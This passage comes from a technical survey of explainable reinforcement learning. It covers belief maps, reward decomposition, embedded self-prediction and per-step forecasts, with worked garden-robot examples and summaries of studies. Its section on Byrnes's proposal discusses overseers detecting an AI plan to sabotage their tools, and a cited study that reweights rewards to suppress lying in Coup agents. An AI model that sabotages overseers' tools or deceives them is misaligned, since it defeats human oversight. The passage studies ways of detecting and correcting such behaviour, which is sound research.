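The taxi experiments also include contrastive maps, which show how the expected future changes if the agent takes one action instead of another. Each is the map for the second action minus the map for the first, with increases and decreases displayed separately. Yau and colleagues report that these comparisons also exposed a failure case in taxi. They had hoped the method would help with this kind of debugging.

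Contrastive maps can highlight a square even when the agent's route has not changed, which can mislead readers. One reviewer noticed this in a comparison where both actions led through the same squares. The reply was that discounting had changed the strength of the entries. For instance, with a discount of 0.9, an action that delays the taxi by one step makes every later square count for 0.9 times as much, even if the route is the same. This explanation requires a discount below 1. The paper's supplement gives 0.9 for taxi, but its main text gives 1.

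Showing only the differences may not be the best choice for human readers. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones. Complete explanations of reasonable size were never worse.

### Why not just simulate the agent?

Two years before belief maps, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presented a method that explains a trained agent by simulating it. The method needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. If none is available, a separate program can learn one from data. The method follows the most probable transition at each step and translates the resulting path into terms a user understands, such as "next to a trap"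 or "in the forest".

A user can also ask why the agent went up and then right instead of following another plan, such as going right until it hit a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named, simulates the resulting policy, and reports which consequences differ. A belief map can't show the consequences of such a plan, because it covers only one chosen action followed by the agent's own policy.

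van der Waa and colleagues showed example explanations to 82 people in a pilot survey. The participants preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions, and liked ample information. The test problem was a simple grid in which the best next move was usually obvious, so explaining a single move may have seemed pointless.

Simulation also has the advantage of working on agents that are already trained. One NeurIPS reviewer asked what belief maps add to simulation, and whether the point was that the agent might misunderstand its environment. In response, Yau and his co-authors trained a blackjack agent on a small, biased replay buffer. Its belief map showed that it expected a hit on 15 always to lead to 20. With a full set of cards, only one rank in thirteen does that. A simulation of the real game draws from the full set, so it did not reveal the false expectation.

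The published paper opens with a similar comparison between two agents, each with a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. One is well trained, while the other learned from a small, fixed buffer and plays badly. The second agent's belief map gives too much weight to going bust after a hit, and Yau and colleagues say this is why it sticks too early. No single card can take a 7 past 21, so the busts the agent expects must come from later hits. Its play alone would show that it is too cautious, and the map adds a possible reason.

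The result depends on the simulator. A transition model fitted to the same biased buffer would also predict that a 15 always turns into a 20, so a simulation using it would reveal the agent's mistake. The reviewer raised this possibility, which the blackjack comparison does not test. Even then, the simulation would show the agent's current route, so it could miss old experience that still affects the values, as in the example of the robot's porch.

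A different criticism of simulation, from Tsuchiya and colleagues, is that a single most likely path can leave out an unlikely outcome with a very high reward or a serious risk. A belief map includes such outcomes in proportion to their weight in the Q-value. But this weakness comes from following only one path, and repeated simulations would catch unlikely outcomes too. Van der Waa and colleagues themselves mention building a full chain of probabilities as an option.

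After reading the reply, the reviewer liked the idea but was not persuaded that it mattered in practice. The example proved that someone could engineer a mismatch, but not that mismatches are a problem in realistic settings. The conference's meta-review of the paper by Yau and colleagues included the same criticism and a request for real-world experiments. The published experiments still use only the three small environments.

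### Whether the maps reveal intent

The paper describes its maps as showing "intended outcomes". Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how anyone could confirm that, and suggested two tests. The researchers could build an agent with a known intent and compare that intent with the map, or they could use a map to change the agent's behaviour.

They pointed to the mistrained blackjack agent, the second theorem and their numerical checks. The blackjack agent comes closest to the first test, because the researchers knew what was wrong with its data and the map showed it. But it tests for a known false expectation about cards rather than a known goal. The theorem and the checks establish that the map is consistent with the Q-values a greedy agent uses to choose its actions, which is a stronger connection than a separately trained forecast would have.

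A map of expected visits still isn't a record of what the agent intends. The garden robot's map gives the flower bed more expected visits than the parcel, although only the parcel earns a reward. Multiplying each entry by its state's reward shows which entries contribute to the value, but this requires the reward function, which is what the agent was trained on.

The same reviewer asked why a map of future states should reveal more about intent than a list of future actions. The reply was that the method could easily produce the actions, but they would be less informative. In taxi, the actions would show the expected number of turns in each direction, while the states show the car's route. In blackjack, the actions would show the average number of hits and sticks, but not the hands in which the agent makes them.

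A third reviewer wanted evidence that the maps help their intended users, whom Yau and his co-authors identified as engineers trying to understand their own agents. They argued against a user study comparing belief maps with explanations based on the agent's present surroundings, because it would only show which kind of information suited the chosen task. They may be right about that comparison, but this leaves open whether engineers find faults faster with belief maps than without them.

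### What is lost with neural networks

A belief map has an entry for every combination of two state-action pairs, so storing it as a table is practical only for small problems. For larger ones, Yau and colleagues train a second neural network to output the map, using the same kind of loss as deep Q-learning. If the states are continuous, the network can estimate a density of visits, or the designer can first group the states into clusters.

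The consistency theorem no longer applies when neural networks replace tables. The researchers attribute this to the networks' random starting weights, which make the map and the Q-values disagree before training begins, so the first step of the induction fails. The second step also fails, because it relies on each update changing only the values for one state and action, and moving H and Q by the same fraction, as it does in a table. Every update to a network changes shared weights and so alters the predictions for other states, and the two networks will not change in the same way. Starting both with outputs of zero would therefore not restore the guarantee.

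Without the theorem, a well-configured map network is still expected to converge to a minimum of its own training error, as a well-configured Q-network does. Both networks can have low error and still give inconsistent results for a particular state. If engineers know the rewards, they can measure the inconsistency by multiplying the map by the rewards. Some deep versions of the successor representation also learn the rewards. In the design that Girstl and colleagues describe, separately trained parts learn to predict the rewards and the expected visits, so a mismatch with the observed return could come from either part.

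Even if the networks matched perfectly, the flower-bed problem would remain, because the consistency equation can't be used to check the entries for unrewarded places. The matched updates guarantee those entries in a table, but not in a network. An overseer worried about side effects would be relying on the entries with the least support.

Yau and colleagues found that the deep version worked well enough in their experiments to give insight into what the agents had learned. Tsuchiya and colleagues doubt that the extra network could be trained successfully in problems with many combinations of states, so their critics cover only the groups a user asks about. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, note that nobody had shown either method to work in complex environments, where people most need explanations.

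## Agents that compute their choices from named predictions

A belief map has no effect on the Q-function it accompanies, and the two can be inconsistent when neural networks replace the tables. Some designs remove this risk by calculating the Q-values from the predictions. The simplest of these splits the reward into named parts and predicts each part.

### One value for each kind of reward

Rewards are often sums. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned from a reward that combined more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths. An agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give it each part separately. The agent learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each part i and takes the action with the highest sum:

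Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the garden robot gets 10 for the parcel and loses 0.5 for each visit to the flower bed. At the gate, the shortcut has a parcel value of 8.1 and a flower value of −0.45, which add up to 7.65. The corridor's values are 7.29 and 0, so the robot takes the shortcut. Subtracting the corridor's values from the shortcut's shows why. The shortcut gains 0.81 by reaching the parcel sooner and loses 0.45 on the flowers. Juozapaitis and colleagues call such a list of differences a reward difference explanation.

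The agent adds the parts to get the value it acts on, so they always sum to that value, even halfway through training or in a neural network. But a part can still be a bad forecast. Training moves each part towards its own target, rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), so what the part learns depends on which next action a′ the program uses.

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates the value of each part of the reward as if the agent will take the actions that are best for that part alone. Suppose the robot stands between two parcels, each worth 10, and the trip ends when it picks up either one. If it waits a step, the value for parcel A is 9, calculated as if it will take A next, and the value for parcel B is also 9, as if it will take B next. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 18, more than the 10 for picking up a parcel, so the robot waits forever.

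Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while the agent's separate values predicted both the treasure and some gold if it stayed where it was. The grid was small enough to calculate the true value of each part exactly, and HRA's values stayed far from them.

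Their own method, decomposed reward Q-learning, finds the next action with the highest total and uses it to update every part. In the two-parcel example, if that action is taking A, waiting is worth 9 for parcel A and 0 for parcel B, so the robot takes a parcel. They prove that each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy when the values are stored in tables. The total follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, so the standard proof covers it. Convergence of the parts is harder to prove because the best next action keeps changing early in training, and an update may not bring a part closer to its final value. After a finite number of updates, this is no longer a problem, and each part converges as a prediction about a fixed policy would.

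The researchers found two surprises in the separate values for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Designers had added shaping rewards, extra rewards meant to guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the pad. These governed almost all of the trained agent's decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most. They also noticed huge positive values for parts that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty, which a single total would have hidden. They traced these values to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive errors early on, and later updates amplified them.

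### Whether the separate values help people

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects, and eight of them use reward decomposition. Two user studies have tested whether reward decomposition helps people understand agents.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people without AI training an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants saw bars for six kinds of expected reward, saliency maps marking which inputs mattered most, both, or neither. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither, although people who saw bars did better on the whole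 than people who didn't.

The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly objects even when it was attacking an enemy. Once trained, it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to the training method, SARSA, which learns from the next action the agent takes, including random exploratory ones. The predicted values therefore included friendly fire that stopped once training was over. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this "paranoia".

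When predicting the agent's next move, however, the participants with both explanations were the least accurate at three decision points, and those with neither were the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other groups combined. Some complained that there was too much to take in.

In Septon, Huber and colleagues' *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged what several agents prioritized most, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. The analysis covered 127 people for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. Reward bars improved participants' answers in both games but didn't make them more confident. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars, because a bar chart of expected rewards shows the agent's priorities almost directly.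 For Pacman, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. They trained the agents with HRA, so participants could read a bar correctly and still be wrong about what the agent would later collect.

### Keeping the parts so that people can reweight them

Byrnes (2021), in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, proposed a similar design for future AI systems of human-level ability. The post, which Byrnes labelled as brainstorming, describes two problems with ordinary value functions. First, when a system gives a thought a high value, overseers can't tell from that value whether the thought is part of a plan to sabotage their tools or a harmless improvement. Second, if the overseers change the reward, the system's values and behaviour adjust only slowly.

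The proposal concerns systems in which a policy suggests actions or thoughts and an evaluator assesses them. The evaluator would learn a separate value for each part of the reward and add these values whenever it compares options. The policy would keep learning from the total error, because learning a separate policy for each part would multiply the computation needed. Byrnes guessed that learning the separate values would add only a few per cent to the computation. The system's behaviour should not change until someone alters the weights in the sum.

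In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) built agents close to this design by splitting the values in a standard method that trains a policy and an evaluator together. The agents performed similarly to those trained with the undivided method. The researchers used the separate values to find and fix problems in both agents and environments.

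Reweighting can correct an agent immediately. If the garden's owner raises the flower penalty from 0.5 to 5, the flower value of the shortcut becomes −4.5 and its total falls to 3.6. The next time the robot reaches the gate, it will take the corridor, which has a total of 7.29. A robot with a single Q-value would have to cross the flowers several more times before it learned to take the corridor.

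The correction is less reliable at earlier steps. Suppose the robot starts on the porch, one step before the gate, and could also take a long path round the garden worth 5.90. Its stored values for going to the gate are 7.29 for the parcel and −0.405 for the flowers, which add up to 3.24 under the new penalty, so it takes the long path. Going to the gate would actually be worth 6.56, because the robot would now choose the corridor there, but the stored values still reflect the old policy, which took the shortcut. If the stored values are exact, the reweighted robot does at least as well under the new penalty as the old policy would have, for the same reason that Barreto and colleagues' agents do when they transfer to new tasks. It may need more training to do as well as possible.

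Old habits would also survive in the policy. Byrnes imagines a person who suddenly stops enjoying other people's admiration. That person would still think of telling jokes, but the idea would no longer appeal to them. Byrnes considers this good enough for safety because the dangerous cases are new, clever plans, which a system would almost certainly evaluate before acting. The argument doesn't cover harmful habits that run without evaluation.

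Byrnes also suggests replacing the sum with the minimum, so that the system acts only if every part of the reward favours the action. In the garden, the shortcut would score −0.45 and the corridor 0, which protects the flowers. But giving up on the parcel would also score 0, so the robot would have no reason to set off.

Commenters on the post pointed out that successor features already allowed quick correction without separate policies. One objected that only model-free agents adjust slowly, because an agent that plans with a world model can look ahead, find that the old outcomes no longer earn anything and change course at once. Byrnes replied that "model-based" covers too many different systems for this to hold in general. In an update, Byrnes expressed more confidence in the idea, partly because of the literature the commenters had found and partly because of a new belief that the human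 brain does roughly the same thing.

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, tested quick correction of lying in agents that played Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. The reward had four parts: 10 for winning, and 1 each for successfully challenging an opponent, getting away with a lie and tricking an opponent into a mistaken challenge. After training, the researchers set the weight on lying to zero or made it negative. The agents became more honest and could still win games.

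Their convergence proof covers the weighted sum but not any part whose weight was zero during training. An overseer might want to keep such a part in reserve to penalise some behaviour later. If the predictions are stored in tables, the argument of Juozapaitis and colleagues could probably show that these parts converge too, because once the policy settles, a part with zero weight is an ordinary prediction about a fixed policy.

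Reward decomposition can only reveal what the reward includes. If the flowers carry no penalty, they have no value of their own and the decomposition doesn't show the crossing. Byrnes's sabotage example has a similar weakness. A system might value both sabotage and honest work because each would help it carry out yesterday's command, and then the same part of the reward would be high for both.

### Predicting features and learning how to combine them

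The embedded self-prediction model, or ESP model, allows predictions of events that earn no reward. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, start with a list of features F that people have named, such as "on the flower bed" or "fuel used". A prediction network learns a general value function for each feature, and a combining network C turns these predictions into the Q-value:

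Q(s, a) = C( Q_F(s, a) )

Q_F is the list of predictions. They are "self-predictions" because they assume the agent follows its own greedy policy, which depends on the predictions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the parts of the reward and C adds them up.

The training method, ESP-DQN, adds the features of each step to the replay buffer. It also keeps older copies of both networks to calculate targets, so that the targets don't shift after every update. For each stored step, the program finds m, the action these copies rate highest in the next state s′. It then calculates two targets, in which a prime marks the older copies:

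Prediction target: F + γQ_F′(s′, m)

Value target: r + βQ′(s′, m)

The discounts γ and β can differ. Training updates the prediction network to reduce the squared error between its output and the prediction target. It updates the combining network to reduce the squared error between the Q-value and the value target, treating the predictions as fixed inputs.

As an example, the robot moves from the gate to the flower bed, the features are the parcel and the bed, and the flower penalty is back at 0.5. If the older copies are already accurate, they predict 1 bed visit, 0.9 parcel visits and a value of 8.5 from the flower bed. With both discounts at 0.9, the targets at the gate are 0.9 bed visits, 0.81 parcel visits and a value of 7.65. If the newer networks currently predict 0.6 bed visits, 0.5 parcel visits and a value of 6, the visit errors of 0.3 and 0.31 change the prediction network, while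 the value error of 1.65 changes only the combining network.

The prediction network therefore trains only on prediction error. If it also trained on the value error, the output labelled "flower bed" might drift towards any number that helped to calculate the value, and the label would no longer be accurate. Reward still influences the network indirectly, because it affects which action m the agent prefers and so which future the network has to predict.

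### When the training provably works

The policy and the predictions depend on each other, so training might not converge. Lin and colleagues prove that it does for a tabular version, which sorts the possible lists of predictions into a finite number of cells, stores one value per cell, and updates the older copies every K steps.

The proof needs two conditions besides the usual ones for Q-learning. First, a small enough change in the predictions must not move them to another cell. As stated, this fails at the borders between cells, so the predictions have to settle away from the borders. Second, if two state-action pairs fall in the same cell after one exact update of the predictions, one exact update of their Q-values must also give them the same value. This condition, called Bellman sufficiency, means that the features must distinguish any two choices that should have different values.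 A robot whose only feature was the flower bed would violate it, because two routes that both avoid the flowers would share a cell even if only one led to the parcel.

While the older copies stay fixed, the predictions approach the result of one exact update. Once they are close enough, they stop moving between cells. Every update to a given cell then has the same expected target, so the cell's value settles too. Each period of K steps therefore nearly matches one round of value iteration, a standard method that converges to the optimal policy. With K large enough, the remaining error is too small to make a worse policy look best. After the policy has settled, the predictions converge to within any chosen margin of their true values for that policy.

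Lin and colleagues leave open whether the result also holds when K is 1, as it does for ordinary Q-learning. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, so they tested those by experiment.

### Explaining why one action beat another

An ESP explanation of why the agent prefers action a to action b consists of the difference between their predictions for each feature and a weight for each difference. Lin and colleagues call the explanation sound if the weighted differences add up to the gap in Q-values:

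Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = W₁Δ₁ + W₂Δ₂ + …

If the combining function is a weighted sum, its own weights times the differences between the two actions' predictions add up to the gap in Q-values. For a nonlinear function, the program finds the weights with integrated gradients, a technique first designed to score the inputs of a neural network. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action b to those for a, measuring how steeply the combined value changes with each feature. Each feature's average slope becomes its weight. At every point on the line, the value changes at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes times the differences. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives the full gap in Q-values, so the explanation is sound. In practice the program averages over 30 points, so the match is approximate.

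Suppose the robot's combining function has learned to calculate 10 × parcel − 0.5 × (flower bed)² − 0.2 × corridor. At the gate it gives 7.695 for the shortcut and 6.948 for the corridor, a gap of 0.747:

| Feature | Shortcut | Corridor | Difference | Average slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Flower bed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.405 |
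| Corridor | 0 | 1.71 | −1.71 | −0.2 | 0.342 |

The slope for the flower bed goes from 0 to −0.9 along the line, so its average is −0.45. The contributions add up to 0.747, as they should.

With more than a hundred features, such a table would overwhelm a reader. A minimal sufficient explanation, which Lin and colleagues adapt from reward decomposition, keeps only the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. The program finds this set by adding positive contributions, largest first, until their sum exceeds the negative total. Here the parcel's 0.81 exceeds the flower bed's 0.405, so the explanation is the parcel alone. The version by Juozapaitis and colleagues also lists the main disadvantages that make those positive contributions necessary, here the flower bed.

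Soundness on its own is a weak requirement, because it sets only one equation for all the weights. A weight of about 9.22 on the parcel and 0 on everything else would also give 0.747 and so count as sound, although it leaves out the flowers. The table is informative because integrated gradients derive the weights from the combining function.

### Results in three games

Lin and colleagues trained ESP agents on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task) and Tug of War, a two-player game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, each player has a base at the end of each of two lanes. Before every 30-second wave, the players buy buildings that produce three types of soldier, each of which beats one of the others. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If neither player does so within 40 waves, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

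One Tug of War agent had 17 features. Twelve gave the damage each soldier type would do to each base, four indicated which base would end up weakest, and one indicated whether the game would last 40 waves. Another agent had 131 features, which added details such as income and surviving soldiers in each part of the map.

They compared these agents with two ordinary deep Q-learning agents, one of which had the same network layout as the ESP agent but was trained entirely on reward. Over 10 training runs, all the agents reached statistically indistinguishable scores on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the ordinary ones or better. The ESP agent with 17 features won nearly every game and was more stable than the one with 131. The ordinary agent with the 17-feature layout consistently failed to learn, probably because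 all its information about the game had to pass through 17 outputs and its training didn't specify what those outputs should represent.

To measure prediction error, the researchers let each agent play on from a set of test states and compared its predictions with what happened. The error was small by the end of training in all three games. In Cart Pole, the error first rose sharply, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost at once and its future is easy to predict.

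Many explanations matched common sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have sped up the rotation. The better chance of a safe landing with the main engine was enough to explain the preference.

Two explanations exposed flaws. In Cart Pole, when the cart was near the right edge, the agent correctly pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. When the researchers mirrored the situation, putting the cart near the left edge, the agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation gave the pole's angle as the main reason. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how much the left boundary mattered, presumably because the cart had rarely been near it in training.

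In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent that attacked heavily in the bottom lane. The agent had enough money to defend but bought only one building. According to the explanation, it predicted that a larger purchase would protect the bottom base, but this was outweighed by the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack, so the researchers suggest training with more varied opponents.

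### Where a sound explanation can mislead

Designers have to supply the features. Lin and colleagues argue that this is often reasonable, because a simulator already contains variables such as speed and position, and experts can name others. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for part of this work, splitting the code of a reward function into named parts. This saves labour when the reward exists as readable code, but the named parts won't include a hazard that the code leaves out.

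How a feature is calculated matters as well as its name. For quantities such as tilt, Lin and colleagues often predict the sum of the changes from one step to the next. If a spacecraft tips far over and then rights itself, these changes nearly cancel out, so the prediction is close to the one for a craft that stayed upright.

Naming a feature makes side effects visible. If "flower bed" is on the list and the combining function ignores it, an overseer will see that the agent expects 0.9 visits to the flower bed and that this prediction contributes 0 to its choice. Similarly, the 131-feature agent expected one purchase to produce more marines, a type of soldier, than another, but its choice depended more on the damage the marines would do than on their number, which contributed almost nothing.

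When the combining function is nonlinear, an explanation of the agent's choice can fail to show how the features work together. Suppose a robot needs both a parcel and a key, and its combining function is 10 × parcel × key. One action is certain to get both, and the other is certain to get neither. Integrated gradients give the parcel and the key a contribution of 5 each. The function 5 × parcel + 5 × key would produce the same explanation. But if the key goes missing, the parcel is worth nothing under the first function and 5 under the second, and the explanation doesn't show this difference.

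Finally, a sound explanation reflects the agent's preference, but that preference can rest on a false prediction. If the owner plants a new flower bed after training, the robot may predict no visits to it and walk straight across, and its explanation would still be sound. Lin and colleagues measured prediction error on states from each agent's own play, so a low error may not carry over to a mirrored track or a new opponent. They also found impossible predictions, such as a negative number of surviving soldiers. An engineer could prevent negative outputs, but that would remove the visible sign of the error and might leave the prediction just as wrong.

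## Predicting when each outcome will happen

The predictions in an ESP model are discounted totals, so an overseer can see what the agent expects but not when. Towers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down has a value of 3.52. The values are close, but the drone collects a coin on each of steps 1 to 4 if it goes down, and nothing until step 4 if it goes up. If the battery lasts only two more moves, the drone will collect two coins by going down but nothing by going up.

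### One prediction for each step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, point out that a value function compresses the future in two ways. It averages over many possible runs, and it adds up everything that happens over time. Their method, Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD), keeps the average but undoes the adding up. For any signal c, it predicts the expected outcome at each later step:

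eₕ(s, a) = E[ cₕ ]

The quantity eₕ is the average value of the signal c at h steps after the agent takes action a in state s, if it follows its policy from then on. If c is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, eₕ is the probability that the event happens h steps later.

A general value function is the discounted sum of these expected outcomes, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

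GVF(s, a) = e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …

Predicting the expected outcome at each step distinguishes futures that have the same discounted total. With a discount of 0.9, a certain visit at step 2 and a 90% chance of a visit at step 1 both total 0.81, but the expected outcomes for steps 0 to 2 are 0, 0, 1 in the first case and 0, 0.9, 0 in the second.

### Building long forecasts from short ones

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes how to learn forecasts like these. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain in exactly a week. Monday's forecast concerns next Monday and Tuesday's concerns next Tuesday, so temporal-difference learning can't use one to correct the other. Sutton's solution was to forecast rain at every interval from one day to seven. Monday's seven-day forecast and Tuesday's six-day forecast concern the same day, so the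 forecaster can move the first towards the second.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version that predicts totals over a fixed number of steps. Ruggeri and colleagues use it to learn their expected outcomes. Let Tₕ(s, a) be the discounted total of the signal over the first h steps, counting the present one. After each move, the program updates the total for every horizon h:

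Tₕ(s, a) ← Tₕ(s, a) + α [ c + γTₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Tₕ(s, a) ]

The action a′ is the one the policy would take in the next state s′, so the program can also learn from experience in which the agent took a different action. T₀, the total over zero steps, is always 0, so the one-step total has a stable target, the signal itself. Once the one-step total settles, the two-step total has a stable target too, and so on up to the longest horizon.

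Unlike an ordinary value function, each prediction in this chain is trained without using its own estimates. When a neural network learns an ordinary value function from another policy's experience, errors in those estimates can feed back and grow without limit. De Asis and colleagues prove that fixed-horizon learning converges under certain conditions, including with neural networks. However, a long forecast can't be accurate until the shorter ones are, and every horizon needs its own predictor.

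To recover what happens at a single step, we subtract neighbouring totals and divide by the discount:

eₕ(s, a) = [ Tₕ₊₁(s, a) − Tₕ(s, a) ] / γʰ

For the garden robot's shortcut, the flower-bed totals at the gate are T₁ = 0, T₂ = 0.9 and T₃ = 0.9. T₂ − T₁ is 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 gives a probability of 1, so the robot is certain to be on the bed at step 1. T₃ − T₂ is 0, so the robot will have left the bed by step 2.

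Dividing by a small number can magnify errors. With a discount of 0.9, the divisor γʰ is 0.12 at step 20, so an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 0.08 in the probability. This doesn't happen if the totals are stored in a table, start at zero and learn from the same experience with the same step size. Subtracting the update for Tₕ from the update for Tₕ₊₁ then cancels the signal c, and dividing by γʰ leaves a rule that moves eₕ(s, a) directly towards eₕ₋₁(s′, a′). The magnification matters when each total has its own errors, as it would in a neural network.

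Ruggeri and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using a discount of 1 for the predictions, so the division changed nothing. They used a discount of 0.99 for the policy. The predictions can use a different discount because a total over a fixed number of steps stays finite without discounting.

The subtraction also works only if all the totals assume the same policy. De Asis and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning in which each horizon has its own greedy policy, so subtracting its totals can give a false answer. Suppose a robot can end its trip at step 1 with a reward of 1, or at step 2 with a reward of 10. Without discounting, the best total over steps 0 and 1 is 1, and the best total over steps 0 to 2 is 10. Subtracting gives a reward of 1 at step 1 and 9 at step 2, which neither route provides. TPD avoids this error by making predictions about one given policy.

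### A taxi that can run low on fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a version of the taxi task with fuel and traffic added, and predicted events up to 30 steps ahead. The predicted plan with 10 units of fuel differed from the plan with 9. The Q-values for the two fuel levels would be two numbers that don't show this change in the planned sequence of events.

Comparing the forecasts for two possible first actions shows which events the rejected action would cause, prevent or delay, and this explained the taxi's preference. The comparison distinguishes delayed events from prevented ones, which is an advantage over contrastive belief maps, where a square can stand out just because the taxi would reach it a step later.

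Towers and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. They compared the agent's forecasts for firing and for doing nothing. The forecast for firing showed a reward soon, and the forecast for doing nothing showed a similar reward slightly later. After that the two forecasts were almost the same, so waiting would do little more than delay the reward.

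### Small average errors and large single ones

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the taxi predictions with the true expected outcomes. The mean squared errors were around 0.0001, which suggests a typical prediction was off by about 0.01. But for the actions the policy chose, the largest error ranged from about 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event. For other actions, the largest error reached 0.78.

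Both results can hold because most events don't happen at most steps, so most predictions are easy. If 783 predictions are exactly right and one is off by 0.28, the mean squared error is still 0.0001. A program that always predicted 0 for an event with a true probability of 1% would get the same score. The low average shows that the forecasts are good overall, but it is little evidence of whether they would predict an uncommon event.

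The error of 0.78 matters for contrastive explanations, which need a forecast for an action the agent rejects. A trained policy rarely takes such actions, so the predictors were probably trained on fewer examples of them. An overseer might then read that the rejected action would almost certainly lead to trouble when it rarely does, or the reverse.

### Why the forecasts tend to be too low

Ruggeri and colleagues note that their method tends to underestimate the probabilities of events because the predictions start at zero. With their step size of 0.1, each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way to its target. After ten visits, the prediction for an event that is certain to happen immediately has reached only 0.65.

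Learning to predict distant events takes longer, as it did for the garden robot, because each forecast depends on a shorter-range one that also started at zero. If a robot always takes the same route and an event is certain to happen at step 10, the prediction at the start of each trip is about 0.42 after 100 trips and about 0.99 after 200.

Individual predictions can also be too high. The largest error for traffic was 0.28, but the true probability never exceeded 0.1, so that prediction must have been an overestimate. A fixed step size could cause this, because it gives recent events a lot of weight. If a prediction is correct at 0.1 and the taxi then meets traffic on three visits in a row, the prediction rises to 0.34.

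Starting predictions at zero makes them err in the wrong direction for rare harmful events. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking over a child's bicycle on each trip. After 500 trips, there is a 61% chance that this has never happened and the prediction is still exactly 0. If it does happen, the prediction for that moment jumps to 0.1, which is a hundred times too high, and after 44 uneventful visits it is too low again. Starting the predictions for harmful events at 1 would reverse the bias. Unfamiliar routes would then look dangerous until the robot had experience of them, and the overseer would have to tolerate many false alarms early in training.

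More data helps, but how much is needed depends on the method and on how the event comes about. Cheng and Weare (2024) argue in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* that the error for a rare event should be small relative to its true probability. By this standard, predicting 0 for the bicycle is a 100% error, although the absolute error is only 0.001. If a program averages over whole runs, the number of runs it needs grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity, so a one-in-a-million event takes about a million runs.

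Cheng and Weare show that a different form of temporal-difference learning, called least-squares, can need far less data. It estimates the chances of moving between states from short stretches of experience, then solves for all the predictions at once. Their test problem was a walk along a row of positions, where the time needed to reach either end grew exponentially with the length of the row. Averaging over whole runs therefore needed exponentially more data as the row got longer. The data the least-squares method needed to keep the same relative accuracy grew only polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the length.

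It works because each move along the row is common, even though the full journey is rare. Similarly, an accident that requires ten steps in a row, each with a 25% chance, happens about once in a million attempts, but a robot can learn the chance of each step from ordinary trips. This doesn't help with an accident that depends on one very unlikely step, such as a wheel falling off. The proof also covers only tables, and TPD uses a different method, gradual updates. The least-squares method gives no estimate for a state missing from the data, so an overseer can't mistake a lack of experience for a low risk.

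### Forecasts added afterwards or built in

Ruggeri and colleagues trained their predictors on a policy that had already finished training, so the forecasts could not affect what the taxi did. The same method can run while the agent is still learning, but the policy then keeps changing. The longest forecasts are likely to be the most out of date, because a change in the policy has to update the forecasts at every shorter horizon before it reaches them.

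If the overseer has a simulator, *TalkToAgent* can split a Q-value over time without training any predictors, by simulating the most probable future and recording when each reward arrives. Because it simulates only one future, it gives each event a single time and doesn't show how uncertain that time is.

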